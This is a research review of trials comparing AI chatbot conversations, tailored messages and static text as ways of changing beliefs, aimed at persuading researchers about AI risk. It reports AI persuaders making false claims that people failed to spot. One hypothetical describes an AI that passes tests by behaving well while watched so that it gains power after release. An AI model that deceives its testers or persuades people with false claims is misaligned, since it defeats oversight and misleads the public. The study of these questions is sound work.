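Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration (1,862 people) or about politics in school classrooms (1,819 people). It almost always argued against the person's starting position. The team randomly assigned about 300 people on each topic to each of these versions:

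- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the person's background and politics;
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case, with the same background information;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model offered no new arguments and asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves.

Two control groups read or chatted about board games.

Most versions moved people's views by 2.5 to 4 points out of 100. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect. Like Santoro and colleagues' experiment on listening, this suggests that getting people to talk about their views does little to persuade them unless they also hear something new.

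Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, built a chatbot from the training materials for deep canvassing and compared it with a three-minute video in which a teacher explains why he thinks immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower university fees. Among 5,198 participants, the chatbot increased support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher's video by 0.35, both compared with an unrelated video. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20, so the video's effect lasted as well as the conversation's.

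In a second experiment on three issues, Chen and colleagues replaced the video with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The advertisements did as well as or slightly better than a newer chatbot.

Of these trials, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) most closely matched the content of the conversations and the text. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. Walter excluded anyone who chose the midpoint and tried to move the rest towards it. One group chatted with GPT-4o. Another chatted with a fellow participant from the other side of the issue, who could earn a $1 bonus for changing the participant's mind. A third group read a list of arguments, and the chatbot and human persuaders were given the same list to draw on.

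| Format | People | Average movement towards the middle |
|---|---|---|
| AI chat | 287 | 0.14 points |
| Human chat | 283 | 0.10 points (unclear) |
| Static text | 277 | 0.24 points |

The text changed opinions the most, although none of the differences between formats was statistically significant. The study had no untreated group, so some of the change may only reflect people giving a less extreme answer the second time. That should have affected all three groups about equally.

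People enjoyed the AI chat most and thought it addressed their individual concerns best, but neither rating predicted who changed their mind once Walter accounted for other ratings. People changed their views more if they said they had learned something, now saw familiar information differently, or trusted the source. These are only correlations, and people may say they learned a lot because they have just changed their mind, but an interview can still feel more personal than an essay without being more persuasive.

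### Why the results differ

Conversation had a clear advantage only when the alternative was very short.

| Trial | Conversation | Fixed message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | About 9 minutes | 200 words | Conversation ahead by 2.9 to 3.6 points out of 100 |
| Argyle and colleagues | Six turns, a few minutes at most | One generic message | No clear difference |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | About 260 words from the chatbot | Three-minute video | No clear difference |
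| Walter | Typically four arguments from the list | All ten arguments on the list | Text ahead, but not clearly |

The advantage of conversation over text seems to shrink or disappear when the text contains as much as the chat does. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a teacher speaking for three minutes at a normal pace would say about 450 words, more than the chatbot typically wrote. Walter's readers saw more than twice as many of the listed arguments as people in a typical AI chat did. Argyle and colleagues had an AI model summarize every message and conversation in one sentence, and the main arguments were much the same in all versions.

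The smaller trials could also have missed a real advantage. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points. If their generic message moved people by 3 points and conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive, as in the British experiments, the difference would have been only 1.2 to 1.6 points. Their result is therefore compatible with the larger trial's if conversation multiplies an argument's effect instead of adding a fixed 3 points.

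Walter's trial was even less precise. The text's effect was 0.10 points larger than the AI chat's, with a standard error of about 0.09, so the data are consistent with anything from a 0.27-point lead for the text to a 0.07-point lead for the chat. By the rule of 2.8 standard errors, the minimum detectable effect was 0.24 points, as large as the text's whole effect. The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that conversation is better, but it can't show that the formats are equal.

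The topic also matters. Most Americans have heard the arguments about immigration many times, which leaves a persuader less to add. In Walter's earlier experiment on American support for Ukraine, a similar chatbot moved people towards the middle by 0.39 points more than a neutral one did, well over twice the movement on immigration. Some of that effect remained a month later, in a survey that Walter had disguised as an unrelated study. AI risk was probably also a less familiar topic for most of the researchers Gates interviewed.

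### AI against debaters and canvassers

The human persuaders in these trials were all amateurs. To compare a chatbot with skilled persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited experts and paid them to compete. British adults discussed one of ten policies in a text chat, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders changed participants' views, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

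| Persuaders | Background and preparation | Effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers; a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | The best from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better at major international competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
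| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points. They beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let the debaters practice against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards, the debaters wrote more and used more facts, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

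The team then made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length. Normally it answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. Under these limits, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. People rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. They also felt somewhat less understood, but that rating fell only about half as much.

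This is the best evidence that information matters more than time. The slowed AI's conversations had as many turns as before, and people waited a minute and a half for each reply, so the conversations can't have taken much less time. Yet they were about 4 points less persuasive. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 helped about as much as going from 20 to 40.

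Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a static text in these experiments. The AI's six or seven replies, at nearly 300 words each, came to about 1,900 words, which is the length of an ordinary essay and longer than the passages in Field's experiment. If people are persuaded by the number of claims, an essay with the same 37 claims might do nearly as well, as long as they read it. They may not, because they can skim an essay, whereas in a chat they have to write a reply before getting the next part.

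People couldn't easily spot false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. Machine learning researchers would probably be harder to fool about their own subject, so a stream of facts that persuades the public might make researchers distrust the persuader.

### What remained months later

Among people who had opposed a policy at the start, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI supported it afterwards, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. Most of the trials in this report can't show that people changed sides in this way. The average effects mostly faded, however. When the team contacted people again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to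 distinguish from zero.

Gates followed up after a similar interval, and about half of the respondents reported a lasting effect. The effect of an hour's discussion of someone's own field may well last longer than that of 15 minutes on a government policy. But the steep decline in the British results is a reason to doubt that close to half of Gates's interviewees had a large change of opinion that lasted.

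Changing what people do seems to require something different from changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. Across the 23 types of conversation it compared, those that changed attitudes most did not produce the most action. Instructions to provide information about the issue helped with attitudes but not with action. In the contest with human experts, an AI that explained what a small donation could achieve got people to give more to charity than professional fundraisers did, though neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. The difference between attitudes and action also fits Hobbhahn's academics, who agreed that AI safety mattered but carried on with their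 own research.

### Is a skilled interviewer essential?

Gates thought that being friendly, knowledgeable and from Stanford had helped. The AI persuaders had no relationship with the person and no reputation to draw on, but they still changed opinions. Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot introduce itself to some people as a human and to others as an AI, and it was equally persuasive in both cases.

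Preparation and selection helped the human persuaders, since the debaters were nearly twice as effective as random laypeople. But canvassers who had held thousands of conversations did no better than amateurs who had won a few rounds of a tournament. No individual clearly beat the AI, and the best had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Within each group, individuals differed by only about 0.7 points, so in this setting it would have mattered little which debater or canvasser someone got. That makes it more likely that another well-prepared interviewer could have achieved results similar to Gates's without a rare personal gift.

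The setting was narrow, though. Everyone communicated by typing, which suits an AI and removes most of the advantage a warm or impressive person would have. The persuaders were strangers to their audience, none of whom had spent a career on the subject. The AI's lead over humans was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid. A machine learning researcher has no such reason to spend 14 minutes with a chatbot designed to change their mind. Chen and colleagues argue that getting people's attention is often harder than persuading them once you have it, and a respected colleague may be much better at getting it than any AI.

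## Answering a person's own objections: does tailoring do the work?

In the political trials, giving an AI persuader someone's age, party or background made it at most slightly more persuasive. But a persuader who knows that a man is 45 and votes Conservative doesn't know why he opposes a policy. People who recommend talking to researchers one-on-one usually mean that the persuader should find out each person's objection and answer it, which is a different kind of tailoring.

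The hypothesis is that a written argument fails because it answers objections the reader doesn't hold and misses their actual one. If the text leaves out the reader's objection, the writer can add an answer to it. If the answer is there but among so many others that the reader gets bored or overlooks it, only tailoring helps. Neither problem takes a conversation to fix. So if the hypothesis is right, a letter that answers the reader's own objection should persuade almost as well as a conversation, and a friendly conversation that never reaches the objection should do badly.

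### Rebutting people's reasons for a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested the idea on believers in conspiracy theories, whom many psychologists considered almost impossible to persuade with evidence. These believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people who believe the same one may rely on different evidence. One person may doubt the Moon landings because the flag seems to wave, and another because of the shadows. An article about the flag won't answer the second person's objection.

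The team recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. An AI model condensed this into a short statement, and the person rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo received the person's reasons and rating, then argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the AI about an unrelated subject.

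In the first experiment, belief fell by 21 percent among people who discussed their theory and by 1 percent in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points. Twenty-seven percent of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. This result is much closer to conversion than anything in the door-to-door trials. A second experiment found a difference of 12.3 points. Belief had not detectably risen when the team contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months. The effects of the British political chats, by comparison, had faded considerably after one month.

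The first experiment had an effect size of d = 1.15, more than ten times that of the immigration canvass. The effect size is this large partly because the team excluded anyone who rated their theory below the midpoint, which kept the initial ratings close together. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points instead of the roughly 15 that these figures imply, the same change would give a d of about 0.7, which is still very large for eight minutes.

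However, nobody in these experiments read a general rebuttal. The AI may have succeeded by answering each person's reasons, by presenting a lot of good evidence, or because people trusted a machine to be neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested the last explanation by telling some of their 955 participants that the same AI was a human expert, which made no significant difference. Boissin argues in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that many earlier corrections failed because they were incomplete, of low quality or too generic. A careful writer could fix the first two faults in a text that goes to everyone, and only the third requires tailoring.

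### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversations at a time to find out what made them work. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4, and the second had 903 and used GPT-5.2.

| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
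| First | AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | People know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Instructions present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Rated statement omits the person's own evidence | 13.3 |
| First | People rate their belief before explaining their evidence | 10.3 |
| First | AI uses no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |
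| Second | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | Single tailored message | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard conversation. The AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. This version included as much rapport-building as the standard one, but its effect was only about a third as large. This fits the canvassing experiment on attentive listening.

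Several of the other versions help rule out measurement problems. The effect was slightly smaller when the AI's aim was announced, but it should have been larger if people had mostly been lowering their ratings to please the AI. The statement that people rated usually included their own evidence. Belief fell at least as much when the evidence was left out, which suggests that people weren't just giving up one piece of evidence while keeping the theory. These comparisons are rough, because the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the effect.

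Shortening the AI's replies cut the number of words by half and the number of factual claims by a third, from 26 to 18 per conversation. If anything, belief fell more than in the standard version, and the data are consistent with the shorter replies being at most about 1.5 points less effective. In the British contest between AI and human experts, by contrast, persuasiveness rose steeply with the number of claims. A possible explanation is that a few claims aimed at a person's actual reasons produce most of the effect and the rest add little, as the hypothesis predicts. But 18 claims is still a lot, and if persuasiveness depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, losing a third of them should make little difference whether or not the hypothesis is true.

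### A tailored message without a conversation

The single message separates tailoring from interactivity. People described their theory and evidence as before, but the AI wrote them only one reply, which they couldn't answer. Compared with the control group, this message had an estimated 79 percent of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58 to 101 percent. The back-and-forth may therefore account for about a fifth of the full conversation's effect, though it could be none or as much as two fifths.

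About 5 percent of people assigned to the conversation left before giving a final rating, compared with less than 1 percent of those who got the message. If everyone who left had kept their original belief, the message would have had about 82 percent of the conversation's effect.

So most of the effect doesn't depend on being able to reply. It may not depend on tailoring either. *Just the Facts* shows that evidence matters a great deal, but it can't separate evidence from tailoring, because every version that contained facts also addressed the person's stated reasons. The simplest test would be to give each person a message that the AI had written for somebody else who believed the same theory. The quality and length would be the same, and only the match would differ. The British political trials show that a single message can do fairly well without tailoring.

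The team asked people whose belief had fallen what had persuaded them, and most mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their theory. But these people had seen only tailored arguments, so they couldn't know how they would have reacted to general ones.

### A conversation against a list of facts

Two trials in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) did include a static text. One ran just after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024, with 472 participants, and the other just after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042. The participants suspected a conspiracy behind the shooting in question. Some discussed their suspicions with an AI for about seven minutes, others read 15 fact-checked points about the event, and a control group debated with the AI whether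 cats or dogs make better companions.

| Question, scored from 0 to 100 | Trial | Conversation compared with control chat | Conversation compared with list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the person's own theory | Trump | −7.0 | −5.6 |
| | Kirk | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| Belief in a cover-up or conspiracy | Trump | −7.0 | −3.2 (unclear) |
| | Kirk | −7.5 | −5.9 |
| Trust in the official explanation | Trump | +2.4 (unclear) | −0.1 (unclear) |
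| | Kirk | +5.1 | +2.2 (unclear) |

These figures imply that the list lowered people's belief in their own theory by only about one point more than a chat about pets did. This looks like strong support for the hypothesis, since a conversation about each person's suspicions worked, while a text that was the same for everyone had almost no effect.

But the list gave facts about the event with little argument, leaving readers to work out what the facts implied. Someone who thought Trump's opponents had staged the shooting would have had to notice which of the 15 points counted against that, whereas the AI made the connection for them. The AI also argued that gaps in the official account aren't evidence of a plot, a point that could have been included in a general essay for everyone. The conversation had no clear advantage over the list on trust in the official explanation, where a plain account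 of the facts is most relevant. A fair test of tailoring would need an essay that argued against the most popular theories.

More people also abandoned the conversation than the list. In the Trump trial, 32 people left the conversation early and nobody left the list. The team sensibly counted those who left as unmoved, but under the most pessimistic assumptions, the conversation's lead over the list in that trial could be due to chance. The lead in the Kirk trial remains even under those assumptions.

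A fixed list has the advantage that someone can check it beforehand. In the Kirk trial, the AI wrongly claimed in 34 cases that Kirk had not been murdered.

The trials don't show whether the conversations' lead over the written list lasted, because one to two months later Costello and colleagues asked people about other events instead of the original shooting, and combined those who had read the list with those who had talked about pets. People who had discussed the Trump shooting were less inclined to suspect that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden, but those who had discussed Kirk's murder were no less suspicious than others about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

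### Letting readers choose

Experiments on genetically modified food and vaccines come closer to a fair test, because the static text contained the same arguments as the tailored version. For *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (2022), Altay, Schwartz and colleagues wrote rebuttals to the most common arguments against genetically modified food. Some people used a chatbot to choose which rebuttals to read, and others saw all of them at once. Both groups became much more favorable to the food, and the team found no evidence that choosing the rebuttals worked better than seeing them all.

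People did use the chatbot to find answers to their own concerns. *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (Brand and Stafford, 2022) reports that, for three of the four arguments, the best predictor of whether someone picked a rebuttal was how negative their view on that point had been. People who got the full list spent longer reading, so choosing may have saved time, but it didn't persuade people any more.

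Everyone who saw the full list saw the answer to their own objection. So the experiment counts against the idea that answers to other people's objections do harm, but it doesn't show that a writer can safely leave out the reader's objection. The list was also short, and a researcher who has to read nine long replies to find the right one might give up.

Brand and Stafford recruited 716 British adults who had said they were against COVID-19 vaccines or neutral about them, and prepared 20 short question-and-answer texts on whether the vaccines were safe, effective, rushed, trustworthy and necessary. Half of the participants chose four of the texts to read, and the other half got four at random. Letting people choose didn't make the texts more persuasive. The share who didn't intend to get vaccinated fell from 54 to 47 percent among those who chose, and from 53 to 42 percent among those who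 didn't.

People who got random texts did no worse than those who chose from a menu, which counts against the idea that people need an answer to their own question. But this may be because the four random texts came from four of the five broad topics, so most people would have read something close to their main concern. People may also choose a question out of curiosity rather than because it is holding them back. And choosing from a menu is much cruder than explaining an objection and getting a reply to it.

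In a Chinese experiment reported in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), 813 people told an AI their concerns about genetically modified food and discussed them with it. Average attitudes rose from 3.8 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. Telling the AI beforehand how risky the person considered the food added 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Also telling it the person's demographic details brought the gain to 0.19 points, which was barely statistically significant. The British political trials had a similar result when the AI knew people's reasons in advance. Since even an AI without this information could respond to what people typed, these experiments show that preparing the AI for a particular person adds little. They can't show what would happen if the AI ignored the person's concerns.

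### Appealing to values

A persuader can also keep the argument and change the value it appeals to. Kalla, Levine and Broockman (2022), in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, tested this in a trial with 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England and 1,034 voters. In conversations about abortion, the canvassers listened for each voter's moral values and fitted their appeals to them. The conversations greatly increased voters' interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed policy opinions.

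This result is encouraging because an earlier canvass on abortion had not changed voters' attitudes. But a comparison between two separate campaigns can't show that tailoring caused the difference. The stronger effect on action also suggests that appeals to values may work best on people who already agree, as most of Arkose's participants probably did. If a machine learning researcher thinks the arguments for AI risk are wrong, appealing to their pride in good engineering won't make those arguments seem more accurate.

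Tailoring an argument to someone's values can backfire if the persuader guesses those values wrong. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on climate change with 3,455 people. Messages that appealed to a person's actual top moral value modestly increased their concern and their support for climate policies. Messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. This is a good reason to be wary of the academic's advice to Hobbhahn's readers to choose AI topics according to a colleague's politics, because a persuader who follows it is guessing from group membership and may guess wrong.

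Reinero and colleagues also found that most liberals and conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. When most readers share a value, a text that appeals to it will suit most of them without tailoring. The same may be true of objections. If most skeptical researchers hold one of the same two or three objections, a short essay can answer all of those objections.

### One objection, three ways of answering it

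Suppose a researcher who builds software for reading medical scans dismisses AI risk because "such systems will be tested before release".

An essay that covers the common objections might give this one a paragraph. It could explain that a test shows only how a system behaves during the test, that a system capable of planning might realize it is being watched, and that nobody can safely rehearse the situation that matters most, in which the system controls something important. This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the researcher's ten years of seeing testing work might mislead her. She may also stop reading before she gets to it.

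Now suppose the writer asks her to say more before he replies. She explains that her team tests every model on scans from hospitals that weren't in its training data, and doesn't release a model that fails. In a message written for her, the writer can agree that this is the right way to test software that reads scans, then explain why it works. The test scans resemble the ones the software will read later, and the software has no plans that depend on passing. But an AI that runs a company would have powers after release that it didn't have in the test. If it had the wrong goal and could plan ahead, passing the test would be a way to get those powers.

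The researcher might have a good reply that the writer didn't foresee, and in a conversation she can make it. For example, she might suggest that the company release the system in stages and stop at the first sign of trouble. The persuader might agree that this would catch many faults, then ask what the first sign would be if the system's best plan was to behave well until the last stage. She might answer that researchers could inspect the system's inner workings instead of relying on its behavior. An honest persuader would concede that this could solve the problem if the tools were good enough. They would then be discussing whether those tools will be ready in time, which she may know more about than the persuader.

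The exchange could also reveal that testing was never her main reason. After discussing it, she might say that none of this will matter for fifty years, which even a good message about testing can't address.

If the results of the conspiracy experiments apply here, the tailored message would achieve most of what the live exchange does. But those participants had described their belief and their evidence in some detail before the AI wrote to them. People often say things like "They'll be tested" quickly, and a message that responds only to those words may answer an objection the person doesn't much care about. Asking a few good questions first would probably improve the message more than adding arguments. The questions could go on a web form, so that one writer, or an AI, could send tailored replies to thousands of researchers.

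### Refuting a false claim and defending a forecast

It is easier to argue against a conspiracy theory than to argue for AI risk. Someone who thinks the flag on the Moon was waving can learn that a rod along its top edge held it out, which removes that reason for doubt. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, nearly half of the AI's distinct claims were specific facts like this. No such fact can settle whether a future AI will resist being shut down. A persuader can offer analogies, experiments on existing systems and arguments about incentives, but an informed researcher can dispute how far any of them apply.

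The trials after the two shootings are a somewhat better guide, because so little was known at the time. In the Trump trial especially, the AI relied less on facts and reasoning than it had with older conspiracy theories, and more on urging people to be careful while evidence was scarce. People's belief in their own theory still fell 7 points more than it did in the control group. That is roughly half the effect in the 2024 experiments, though these trials used different AI models and included people who were only half convinced.

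Advice to be careful works against any confident belief, so a skeptic could give the same advice to someone who worries about AI. It could persuade a researcher to stop calling AI risk nonsense, but not convince them that the risk is serious.

Climate change is a closer comparison because it also involves forecasts. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism*, published in Nature Climate Change, reports that conversations with ChatGPT made climate skeptics less skeptical, but the effects were modest, varied between studies and tended to fade. Climate forecasts are also based on far more data than forecasts about advanced AI.

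In Just the Facts, people who had already heard many arguments against their conspiracy theory changed their minds about as much as anyone else. But those who had found such arguments weak changed less, by about 3.5 points for each standard deviation. The team ran this analysis after collecting the data, and the evidence for the difference is thin. If the difference is real, researchers who have read the case for AI risk and found it weak would need a better argument, and tailoring the usual one to their objection might not help much.

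The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week collaboration were unusually stubborn, but they show that people can hear long answers to their own objections and still think their side has the better argument.

Even a convincing answer deals with only one objection. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long experiment in which 67 people judged whether news items were real and then discussed them with an AI. The AI helped people correct their mistakes about those items, but by the fourth week they were about 15 percent less accurate at judging new items on their own. The study was small, and spotting fake news is not much like weighing a forecast. But a researcher who accepts a good reply about testing will soon hear a different objection from a colleague and have to judge it without the persuader's help.
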